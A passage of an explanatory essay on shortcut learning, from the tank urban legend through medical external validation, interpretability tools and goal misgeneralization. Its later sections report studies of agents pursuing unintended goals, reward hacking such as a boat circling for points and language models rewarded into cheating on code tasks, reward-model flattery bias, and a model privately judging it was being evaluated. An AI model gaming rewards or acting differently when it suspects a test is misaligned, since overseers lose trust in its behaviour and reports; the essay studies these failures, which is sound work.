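Neural networks have done better than those older programs, at least when the new pictures closely resemble the old ones. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as the originals, and paid workers on the same platform to check them. Accuracy was roughly 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test. The best network's accuracy fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent.

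The newest networks' scores fell slightly less than those of older networks, and the ranking of the networks hardly changed. This is evidence against the suspicion that researchers had spent a decade tuning their networks to the old test, since the newest networks' scores should then have fallen the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new pictures were slightly harder. They could recover the original scores almost exactly by choosing only the easiest candidate pictures.

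Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, explained most of the rest of the drop. They studied a version of the new test meant to match the old one in selection frequency, the share of workers who agree that a picture shows the object on its label. Measured selection frequency is an estimate, so pictures chosen for a high estimate will include some that got it by chance. After measuring it again and correcting for statistical bias, Engstrom and colleagues accounted for all but about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop.

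This result is reassuring about overfitting but provides little evidence about shortcuts. Both sets of photographs came from Flickr, so if Flickr users usually photograph dogs on lawns, a network that identifies dogs by the lawn will do well on both. Xiao and colleagues' experiments with pasted backgrounds showed that networks trained on ImageNet rely on surroundings to some extent.

### Telling the datasets apart

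Torralba and Efros also trained a program to say which of twelve collections a picture came from. It was right 39 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for guessing. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with a modern network and three much larger collections from the internet. The network correctly named the source of 84.7 per cent of new pictures. Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning, who could browse the training pictures for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4 per cent. When Liu and He shrank the pictures to 32 pixels on a side, the network still got 68.4 per cent right, so it was not relying only on fine traces such as those left by file compression.

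A network that can recognise which collection a picture came from will not necessarily fail on pictures from elsewhere. If two photographers with different lenses each took 50 pictures with tanks and 50 without, a network could learn to tell the photographers apart, but training would not reward it for using the lens because this would not help it find tanks. The lens could become a shortcut only if one photographer took most of the tank pictures. Liu and He found that networks can detect differences between collections, but not whether a network trained for another task would use those differences or perform worse because of them. This matters because researchers in many fields now use this game to measure bias. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) mentions its use on 15 collections of brain scans.

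Liu and He measured the harm separately. They trained a network without labels on each of six collections and compared the networks' errors on all six. Every network did best on the collection it was trained on, but the gaps varied a lot. On pictures from the LAION collection, the error was 1.78 for the network trained on LAION, 1.80 for the one trained on DataComp and 2.76 for the one trained on YFCC. LAION and DataComp both come from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and are hard to tell apart. When Liu and He played the game with all 20 possible sets of three collections, the network scored below 80 per cent only on the four sets that included both. So there seems to be some connection between being easy to recognise and transferring badly, though the size of the loss can't be worked out from a score in the game.

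Branwen also notes that networks trained on ImageNet have set records on other collections after fine-tuning. This is evidence that the networks learn useful features. But fine-tuning includes further training on the new collection, which the army's network did not get before the Pentagon tried it.

### Medical models at other hospitals

Medicine has the most systematic figures, because researchers there sometimes carry out *external validation*, which means testing a model on patients from a place that did not supply its training data. The Pentagon does roughly this in the tank story. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 programs tested this way. Performance fell for 81 per cent of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, it fell by at least 0.05 for 49 per cent of all 86 and by at least 0.10 for 24 per cent.

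Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, found much the same for models that predict which intensive-care patients will deteriorate. They compared AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates than to one who doesn't. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a loss of 0.05 means the model ranks five more of every hundred such pairs wrongly. The average loss at a new hospital was 0.037, and about half of the models lost more than 0.05. The worst lost 0.391. Some improved, one by 0.140, probably because the new hospital's patients differed from the old one's.

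These losses are mostly moderate, which seems to favour Branwen, but AUROC can understate the harm. Rockenschaub and colleagues describe a 2019 competition to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in which AUROC fell only mildly at a new hospital. But the predictions there scored worse than making none on a measure that rewarded timely warnings.

Reviews of single diseases vary more. Several of the Parkinson's disease models in *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* kept their accuracy on outside data, but the AUROC of one that used speech recordings dropped from 0.98 to 0.78. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* reports that models detected 92 per cent of lupus cases in studies with only internal tests and 90 per cent in studies with external ones, but the prediction interval for another external study runs from 32 to 99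 per cent. In *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer*, internal scores rose slightly between 2019 and 2026 while external scores declined gradually.

A drop in a model's performance at a new hospital does not show that the model relied on a shortcut. In *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, the share of healthy patients that one model correctly cleared fell from 94 to 70 per cent, but the new patients were elderly, and their anatomy or the quality of their scans may have caused the drop.

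### COVID-19 and leakage

The worst figures come from research on diagnosing COVID-19 from chest images. A 2021 systematic review found 2,212 papers from January to early October 2020, of which 62 passed screening for relevance and quality. The reviewers judged none of the models to be of potential clinical use. Sixteen of the 62 papers used the same pneumonia images for comparison, and these came from children aged one to five. A network trained to distinguish these images from those of adults with COVID-19 could score very well by detecting age, much as the network in the tank story detected the weather. Forty-eight of the papers tested their models only on data from the same source as the training data.

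The finding of "none" reflects problems with the papers as well as the models, since the reviewers also objected to small samples and poor documentation. A pandemic is also not a typical period for research. But in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, researchers built models in the same way and found that most of the models' performance came from shortcuts. They also warned that external data may contain the same shortcuts, in which case an external test will miss them.

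The COVID-19 review is one of many that Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton have collected on *leakage*, which usually means that information from the test data has got into the training data. Their paper *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023) reports 294 affected papers in 17 fields. By May 2024 their online list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. Where reviewers stated how many papers they had checked, the affected share ranged from 18 of 122 in a review of brain imaging to all 17 in a review of satellite imagery.

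Most of these faults differ from the one in the tank story. Many of the papers had no separate test set or used the same examples for training and testing, and the army's researchers avoided both mistakes. Kapoor and Narayanan also count it as leakage when a test set doesn't represent the cases the researchers make claims about, as was true of the army's second hundred photographs. The closest label for this fault is sampling bias, which only six of the 41 entries on the list mention. Those six entries cover 93 of the 648 papers, and five of the six also mention other faults.

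Leakage can still matter a great deal. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage in four well-known studies that used machine learning to predict civil wars, the complex models did no better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method.

### What the figures allow

The count of 648 papers can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many papers a full search would have to cover. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* calls the figure a probable "vast underestimate", and suggests that medicine dominates the list because medical researchers check one another's work more. On the other hand, the list contains only reviews that found errors. A paper reporting that some field's models work well elsewhere would not be on it, and might be harder to publish.

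Rockenschaub and colleagues' intensive-care review found 572 studies, of which only 84 included external validation, and 82 of those reported AUROC. About half of the 82 models, or 41, lost more than 0.05 in AUROC. The share of all 572 that would lose that much is therefore between about 7 per cent, if none of the models without such a result would, and 93 per cent, if all of them would. The share would be about half if the untested models resemble the tested ones, but Rockenschaub and colleagues suspect that the untested ones are worse, since a team that plans to test its model elsewhere has a reason to build one that works there. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* similarly suggests that groups with stronger methods may be more inclined to seek an outside test. In kidney disease, 136 of the 169 studies in *From chronic kidney disease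 classification to genuine early prediction* had no clearly identifiable independent test of any kind.

Branwen asked about deployed systems, but most of the models in these reviews are research prototypes. A company that discovers a shortcut before release can fix the product or drop it without telling anyone, which would make deployed systems better than the published ones. A fault that survives release may also go unnoticed. Rockenschaub and colleagues mention a commercial sepsis score that performed much worse than expected in use, which independent researchers discovered by evaluating it. The shortage of famous failures is therefore weaker evidence than Branwen takes it to be.

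Branwen is probably right that models seldom collapse to guessing, as in the story, at least among those that somebody has tested elsewhere. But about half of the tested medical models had a loss in performance large enough to matter to a hospital choosing a model. The share of those losses due to shortcuts could be very small or very large, because the reviewers recorded how far the scores fell but could seldom find out why.

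## Whether inspecting a network reveals what it has learned

If researchers could see what the hospitals' models responded to, they might be able to explain why the scores fell. Fraser argued in 1998 that a network of more than a few dozen neurons is virtually impossible to analyse. Researchers have since built many tools for analysing networks, and the makers of one tried it on a photograph of tanks.

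Someone who already suspects that a network has learned the weather hardly needs tools for inspecting it. In Fraser's version, the scientists could have brightened a photograph of a tank, run it through the network again and seen whether the answer changed. They were baffled because they had no possible explanation to test, and coming up with one is much harder than testing it.

### Covering the sky

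An *occlusion test* examines a network using only its inputs and outputs. As *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes it, a computer covers part of a picture with a grey square, runs the altered picture through the network and records how much the output changes. It then moves the square by a fixed step and repeats the process until the square has covered every part of the picture. The recorded changes form a map of which areas the output depended on.

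*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) describes a kind of saliency map that is computed using calculus instead. For each pixel, the computer calculates how much the score for "tank" would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter, then draws the most influential pixels brightest.

Henderson and Rothe (2017), in *Picasso*, put both methods into a free program. They quoted Yudkowsky's version of the tank story, acknowledged that it might be apocryphal, and asked whether their program could have helped the Army researchers. Their test picture was a US Army photograph of light tanks from 1918. The network still classified the picture as a tank when the square covered parts of the sky, but its confidence fell sharply when the square covered parts of the treads. The brightest pixels in the saliency map also lay mostly on the tank.

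They tested VGG16, a standard network that had not been trained on tanks photographed under only one kind of sky. The maps therefore show what a sound tank detector looks like, but not how the Army's would have looked.

The imaginary network that adds up 10,000 pixels and outputs "tank" when the total is below 550 can fill that gap. Every pixel counts equally, so its saliency map would be an even grey. A tank under cloud gives an average total of 100, all of it from the tank. If the square were as bright as a cloudy forest and covered the tank, the total would fall to about 0, further below the threshold, and the network's confidence that there was a tank would *rise*.

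Either map would have shown the researchers that their network was ignoring the tanks, as Branwen expects of a routine check, but not that it was relying on the weather. A network that measured how the film was developed, as in Minsky's version, would produce the same even grey.

### Wolves, huskies and newsgroups

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that hides many different combinations of patches in a picture and records the classifier's output for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum that predicts the output based on which patches are visible. The patches with the largest weights are the explanation.

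Ribeiro and colleagues built a bad classifier to find out whether people would notice its flaw. They trained it on 20 photographs, chosen by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier applied logistic regression, a simple weighted formula, to features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 more photographs, it labelled the animal a wolf if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and a husky otherwise, regardless of what the animal looked like.

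The researchers showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one advanced course in machine learning. Eight answers were right, and the other two misidentified a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
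|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible clue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The students had an advantage over the army because the two mistakes came from the kinds of photograph missing from the army's collection. Twelve students named the snow before seeing any explanation. The experiment had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the improvement, though probably not most of it.

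Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that they had trained the bad classifier intentionally, so their study is evidence about what people notice, not about how often classifiers go wrong by accident. People often retell it as an accident, however. Nikolaychuk did so in 2017, and Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, mention wolves and huskies alongside accidental cases when they warn of classifiers that do well in tests but will fail in the real world.

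A less famous experiment in the same paper did use an accidental fault. A standard collection of posts from internet newsgroups includes headers and authors' names, which help to identify whether a post came from the Christian or the atheist group. A classifier trained on these posts got 94.0 per cent right in the ordinary test but only 57.3 per cent on pages from religious and atheist websites, where guessing would give 50. A second classifier, trained after researchers had removed many of the misleading words, scored 88.6 per cent in the ordinary test and 69.0 per cent on the websites, so anyone choosing by the ordinary test would have picked the classifier that did worse on the websites.

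Online workers with no expertise in machine learning compared explanations of the two classifiers and were good at picking the better classifier. Other workers read explanations of the worse classifier and deleted words that seemed irrelevant to religion. After three rounds, which took just under 11 minutes in all, the retrained classifiers did much better on the websites. Nobody had told these workers which words were the problem, so they discovered shortcuts that they had no particular reason to suspect.

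Inspection is easier with text than with images, because anyone can see that a person's name is a poor guide to whether a post is about Christianity, but a highlighted patch of forest is much harder to interpret.

### The mark on the horses

The best-known accidental discovery in pictures involves PASCAL VOC 2007, a contest collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues examined two classifiers that did very well on it. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which, like Landecker's method, divides a classifier's final score among the pixels.

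One classifier's score for some horse pictures came mainly from the lower left corner, where a small tag named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which was distinctive of that class. According to Samek and Müller, many of the horse photographs came from Flickr with a copyright watermark that the contest's organisers and participants had overlooked for years.

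Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of a horse picture, which greatly weakened the classifier's decision. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These results are much stronger evidence than the map alone, and Landecker's study of blurred backgrounds lacked evidence of this kind.

The classifier that relied on the tag used Fisher vectors, an older statistical way of summarising a picture, and was not a neural network. The neural network in the same study relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag barely affected it. So the horse case is poor support for a warning about neural networks in particular. However, *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reports training a VGG16 network on the same collection and finding that the watermark was highly relevant to its answer for a picture of a horse.

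Lapuschkin and colleagues' neural network also had a shortcut, which people had missed when looking through its maps for all 20 classes. The researchers found it by having a computer map every picture in a class and group similar maps, so that a person had to look at only a few typical ones. The same procedure separated four ways in which the Fisher-vector classifier recognised horses: by the horse and rider, by the tag in upright pictures, by the tag in wide pictures, and by hurdles and other surroundings of horse-riding.

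Sorting the maps for the aeroplane pictures by computer revealed that the network used the edges of the picture. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the borders of the others, and around aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's answers. Like the network in the tank story, this one had partly learned to recognise a sky, which nobody had suspected before the sorting.

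### When nobody names a suspect

These successes don't show how often inspection fails, because a shortcut that nobody finds doesn't get into a paper. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, therefore planted shortcuts and tried to find them.

They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class of each collection. For example, they put a hospital's initials on the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty. To check that a model had learned to use the added feature as a shortcut, they added it to pictures that the model had placed in other classes and counted how many the model then moved to the marked class. They called a model faulty if it moved more than 85 per cent and sound if it moved fewer than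 10 per cent.

They then tested three kinds of explanation. The first was the saliency map, in four forms. The second, called TCAV, measures how much the network's answer depends on a concept, such as stripes, which the user defines by supplying examples. The third ranks the training pictures by how much they influenced an answer.

When the researchers knew about the tag and gave the faulty model a tagged picture, the saliency maps marked the tag, but they also marked it for models that ignored it. Adebayo and colleagues scored each map by its similarity to an ideal one that marked only the tag, with 1 for a perfect match. On the dog pictures, the simplest kind of saliency map averaged 0.71 for the faulty model and 0.76 for the sound one. On the hand X-rays, the average was higher for the faulty model, as it should be, but only by 0.65 to 0.56. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence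 that a model uses the tag. TCAV gave fewer false alarms, but it can't find a concept that the user hasn't thought of.

The researchers also imagined an engineer who did not know about the tag and had only untagged pictures. A map of an untagged picture cannot mark the tag, and none of the methods reliably revealed the fault. The army's position was better in one respect, since every photograph has some weather in it. But weather is more like the blurred background than the tag, and the methods struggled to detect the blur even when the researchers were looking for it.

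Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. The scale ran from 1, "definitely not", to 5, "definitely". Only some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | No warning, sound model | No warning, faulty model | Warning, sound model | Warning, faulty model |
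|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV tended to reject the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that none of the methods works for people who don't know what to look for. Without a warning, however, people who saw a saliency map or TCAV's results gave the faulty model a median rating one point below the sound one, while people who saw no explanation gave both models the same median rating. The explanations seem to have made some people hesitate, but an engineer who hesitates may still release the model.

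*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more hopefully, that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to compare all kinds of explanation on that task.

False alarms also affect newer methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it made a very large number of comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues cite reports that several methods of explaining networks, including some that test causes, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical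 estimate and testing it against specific alternatives.

### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

Many engineers now start from a large model that somebody else trained without labels, and add a small classifier. A shortcut in the large model can spread to every classifier built on it. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for such shortcuts without first deciding what they might be.

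One of their models was PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP. They used it to build a COVID-19 detector from 2,597 older chest X-rays without the disease, all from the US National Institutes of Health, and 535 from a newer collection, some with the disease and some without. Its accuracy, with the two classes weighted equally, was 88.6 per cent. It classified all the older test pictures correctly but raised a false alarm on 40 per cent of the newer pictures without COVID-19. Somebody who saw only the overall score, or didn't know where the pictures came from, could easily have missed this.

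Kauffmann and colleagues' method takes two pictures that a model treats as similar and identifies which pairs of details, one from each picture, account for the similarity. For pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, it identified the writing on the images. The method needed neither diagnoses nor records of which collection each picture came from. In the ordinary version of CLIP, a logo in the corner contributed to the similarity between two pictures of garbage trucks. When the researchers put the logo on every picture in a test of truck types, accuracy fell from 85.0 to 80.5 per cent, a real loss but much smaller than the failure in the Pentagon's test.

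They also examined a simple program that detects faulty products by comparing each photograph with pictures of sound ones. An ordinary map of how much each pixel contributed to the program's result showed that most of the contribution came from the actual defects, but some came from the empty background for no obvious reason. The researchers then rewrote each picture as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and measured the contributions of the patterns as well as the pixels. The unexplained part came mostly from the finest patterns. When they switched to resizing software that smooths away such detail, the program missed 26 per cent of defects, up from 4 per cent, even though the pictures were better quality.

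This technique would have suited the tank network. The coarsest pattern in such a sum is the average brightness of the whole picture. For a network that only adds up pixels, the technique would attribute the entire output to that one pattern, whereas an ordinary saliency map would be an even grey. An inspector can therefore discover a shortcut only if somebody has chosen to divide the picture into terms that happen to fit it.

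### Turning internal activity into words

A map of a picture is far less than the full analysis that Fraser thought impossible. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years attempting something like that analysis for language models, by breaking a network into understandable parts and describing how they work together. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) explained why the team had moved towards work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was proving tractable. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) had described a similar turn away from full reverse-engineering by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier.

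*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do the translation. At any moment, a language model's internal activity is a long list of numbers. One copy of the model turns the list into a written description, and a second copy reconstructs the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so a description that omits something important earns less reward.

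The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the researchers checked their main findings by other methods. In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes took a situation to be an evaluation without saying so. The descriptions also helped automated auditors investigate a deliberately misaligned model, in some cases without access to its training data.

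This helps discovery because the inspector doesn't have to list suspected concepts, as TCAV requires, or guess where in a picture to look. Lindsey says it is increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and use tools that inspect internal activity. But the army couldn't have used these translators in their current form, because both start as copies of the language model under study, and a network that only sorts photographs can't process language.

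Some researchers think it is too soon to retreat from full explanation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay presented as a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that people can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of adjustable numbers. Researchers had found almost no understandable neurons in the last layer of an early Inception network. Cammarata reports that ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, make 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in language models given extra training.

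If Cammarata is right, Fraser's limit of a few dozen neurons was far too low. But knowing what each neuron responds to would not show what a network relies on. For example, a network could have a neuron that clearly responds to snow and still tell wolves from huskies by their faces.

### How much of Fraser's claim still holds

Anyone who suspects a particular visible shortcut can test for it in a network of any size by adding it to some pictures, removing it from others and comparing the network's outputs, so Fraser was wrong about confirmation. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this with the source tag without needing to understand individual neurons. Explanations alone are less dependable, since Adebayo and colleagues' maps often marked a tag that the model did not use.

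He was partly right about discovery. Inspection has exposed shortcuts that nobody was looking for, including the aeroplanes' borders, the writing on the X-rays and the bubbles around Dietterich's insects. These cases refute the claim that people can never tell what a large network has learned. But most of the people who found these shortcuts were specialists, and the shortcuts were recognisable once a map had highlighted them. Adebayo and colleagues' results suggest that an ordinary engineer who didn't already suspect a shortcut would often miss it.

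Fraser concluded that people should be slow to trust a network because they can't be sure it isn't cheating. That advice holds even when an inspection finds nothing, because no current method can rule out a shortcut the user hasn't thought of. The scientists in his story found the answer by going back to the photographs, and that approach is still useful. Landecker did the same after a map highlighted the backgrounds.

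## Whether the lesson carries over from classifiers to goals

An undetected shortcut makes a classifier give wrong answers. Writers on AI risk also want to conclude that if a classifier can learn the wrong criterion without anyone noticing, a machine that acts in the world can learn the wrong goal unnoticed. Yudkowsky used the tank story to make this argument against Hibbard.

The lesson carries over from classifiers to goals only if a system pursues goals, stays competent when conditions change and escapes correction until it is too late, and the army's network did none of these things.

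### The coin at the end of the level

The closest experimental parallel comes from video games. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play CoinRun. An agent is a program that tries out actions, and training makes the ones that led to reward more likely. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which earns a reward of 10 and is the only source of reward. A computer generates the levels, so memorising a route doesn't help.

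During training the coin always lay at the right-hand end, against a wall, and the agent learned to get there reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin. This is an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a trained agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new conditions even though its training reward was correct.

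The agent's mistake has the same structure as the army's. "Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward in every training level, just as "tank" and "cloud" gave the same answer for every photograph. The confound is in the reward data, the record of what the agent did and what it earned, even though no single reward was wrong. More levels of the same kind would not have helped. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 of them still learned the wrong goal. But when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, their agent went for it much more often.

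*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that ordinary training is susceptible to this fault if the situations that separate the two goals are rare enough. Suppose the coin is elsewhere in one level in 1,000. Always running right lowers the agent's average reward by at most 0.01, from 10, so training barely corrects it. The paper proposes minimising the agent's worst *regret*, the gap between the reward it received and the most it could have received. In the rare level, that gap is the full 10. Like training for the worst group of pictures, this works only if the training can produce such a level.

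### Whether the agent has a goal

Langosco and colleagues define an agent's goal by its behaviour. They compare two explanations of the agent's path, one in which it was seeking some reward and one in which it was following a rule without seeking anything. In a small grid world, they found a probability of 0.9999 that a program that kept going to the goal's old position was seeking a reward. The probability was 0.07 for a program that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point moved.

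The CoinRun agent's goal was somewhat mixed, however. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it reached it, so it was heading right rather than for the wall. Another part of the program, which estimates future reward, gave the highest value to positions beside the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. Yet the agent collected the coin more often than it would have if it could not see it.

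Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested more systematically whether such behaviour is coherent. They trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape. Most of the agents had a second round of training, usually with a different object. Brown and Young then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Training had never specified which object in a pair to prefer. They used three-quarters of each agent's choices to give every object a score. The scores predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs, so the agents' choices were largely consistent. Preferences from the first round also persisted after the second.

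The agents mostly relied more on shape than colour, but one of Langosco and colleagues' agents, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Brown and Young could predict their agents' preferences fairly well from the agents' training histories, but nobody has shown that such predictions work outside toy mazes.

Researchers designed all these tests to separate two goals. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a case that nobody had set up for that purpose. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that it didn't know. In training, it could often follow a partner that knew the order. The team then substituted a partner that always visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent skilfully followed this partner through the obstacles and incurred repeated penalties, although it could observe its own rewards.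 It did far worse than an agent moving at random.

That last comparison matters for the argument about risk because an agent that keeps its skills can do more damage than one that loses them. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it only got stuck, much as the tank network became useless. But Shah, Varma and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their other examples to display the fault, so these are weak evidence of how likely it is in practice.

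### Whether a wrong reward is the greater danger

In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Branwen argues that the story draws attention to bad data, which is a lesser problem than a wrong reward. A network trained on bad data does its job poorly until its mistakes are used to correct it, whereas a better learning algorithm only pursues a wrong reward more effectively.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes the standard illustration, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The designers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, but the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and keep hitting targets as they reappeared. According to Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), its boat crashed, caught fire and went backwards, yet the agent scored about 20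 per cent more than human players.

Google DeepMind (2020) says this happened because rewarding intermediate steps changed which behaviour was best. Such rewards avoid this problem if they are "potential-based", which roughly means that the agent's reward equals the change in a value assigned to its position. If the boat earned 10 points for advancing 10 metres and lost 10 for going back, a full circle would earn nothing, whereas targets that reappear give it points on every lap.

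Language models also respond to wrong rewards. In *"It's Just a Small Weapon"* (2026), training that rewarded cheating raised a model's rate of cheating on programming tasks from 3 to 38 per cent. Earlier training meant to give models a good character did not prevent this there, though those models cheated about half as often on another kind of task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that agents kept pursuing a flawed reward as model size increased to 14 billion parameters. This is evidence that greater capability doesn't cure the problem, but it doesn't support Branwen's expectation that greater capability makes it worse.

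Branwen also thinks that unsuitable measures of success are far more common than serious dataset bias. Branwen supports this with a long list of anecdotes like the one about the boat, but these, like the tank story, can't show how common either problem is.

The main reply to Branwen is that CoinRun had the right reward. One can tell the two faults apart by scoring the unwanted behaviour with the training reward. The circling boat scores very well, whereas the agent that runs past the coin scores badly. So a designer who got the reward right could still end up with an agent that competently pursues something else. Branwen's contrast between doing the right thing poorly and doing the wrong thing well omits this case.

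His point about correction is stronger, since a few training levels with the coin elsewhere greatly changed the CoinRun agent. But correction has to come before the damage is done. Shah, Varma and colleagues tested an agent that never stopped learning and was rewarded for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. At first the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster always increased its reward. By the time it was good at chopping, it had destroyed nearly all the trees, and it learned to leave some only after a long period with almost no reward. In a version where trees could not grow back once they had all gone, the agent cut down the last one and could never recover.

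A correction can also fail to carry over to another situation. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to imitate two invented characters. Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. After this training, the model played each character about half the time. Rewarding correct answers to A questions made it play Alice almost always. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on questions labelled A, but fell from 40 per cent to zero when the same questions were labelled B.

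In another version, the label was a year. Training on questions from 2025 improved the model's answers for 2025 but not for 2026 or 2027, and further training on 2026 still left 2027 uncorrected. Barzdukas and colleagues built these patterns into the model and don't expect natural failures to look much like them. Their result shows that repeated correction can fail to fix the next year's answers every time, but it isn't evidence that this tends to happen.

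### When the reward is itself a classifier

The problems of bad data and wrong rewards overlap in the training of language models. Engineers often train a *reward model* on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use its scores as the reward for a language model. A confound in those choices becomes an error in the reward. Hibbard's proposal had this structure, and so would a robot photographer rewarded according to the output of the army's tank network.

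*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) looked for such confounds. In a sample of 2,500 training examples, people had chosen the answer with technical jargon 54.4 per cent of the time when only one of the two answers contained it. The researchers then rewrote answers to make them longer, vaguer or more full of jargon, changing as little else as they could, and compared the reward models' choices with those of human judges. For vagueness and for jargon, the reward models disagreed with the majority of judges more than half the time. Training had apparently turned a slight preference in the data into a strong one. Further training on examples that contradicted five such biases reduced the average disagreement only from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent.

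Other attempts at correction have met the problem the Dreyfuses raised, that removing one coincidence can leave another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a reward model's bias toward long answers can shift the pressure to related features, most likely flattery and a confident tone. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes retraining a reward model on answers that had exploited it. A language model trained against the new version first improved on a separate test and then got worse while its reward kept rising, as before.

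*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a language model rewarded for positive text learned to steer every story it was given towards a wedding party.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented accident in released products, in which the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. Months later, OpenAI found that a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2 per cent of the datasets it checked. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin".

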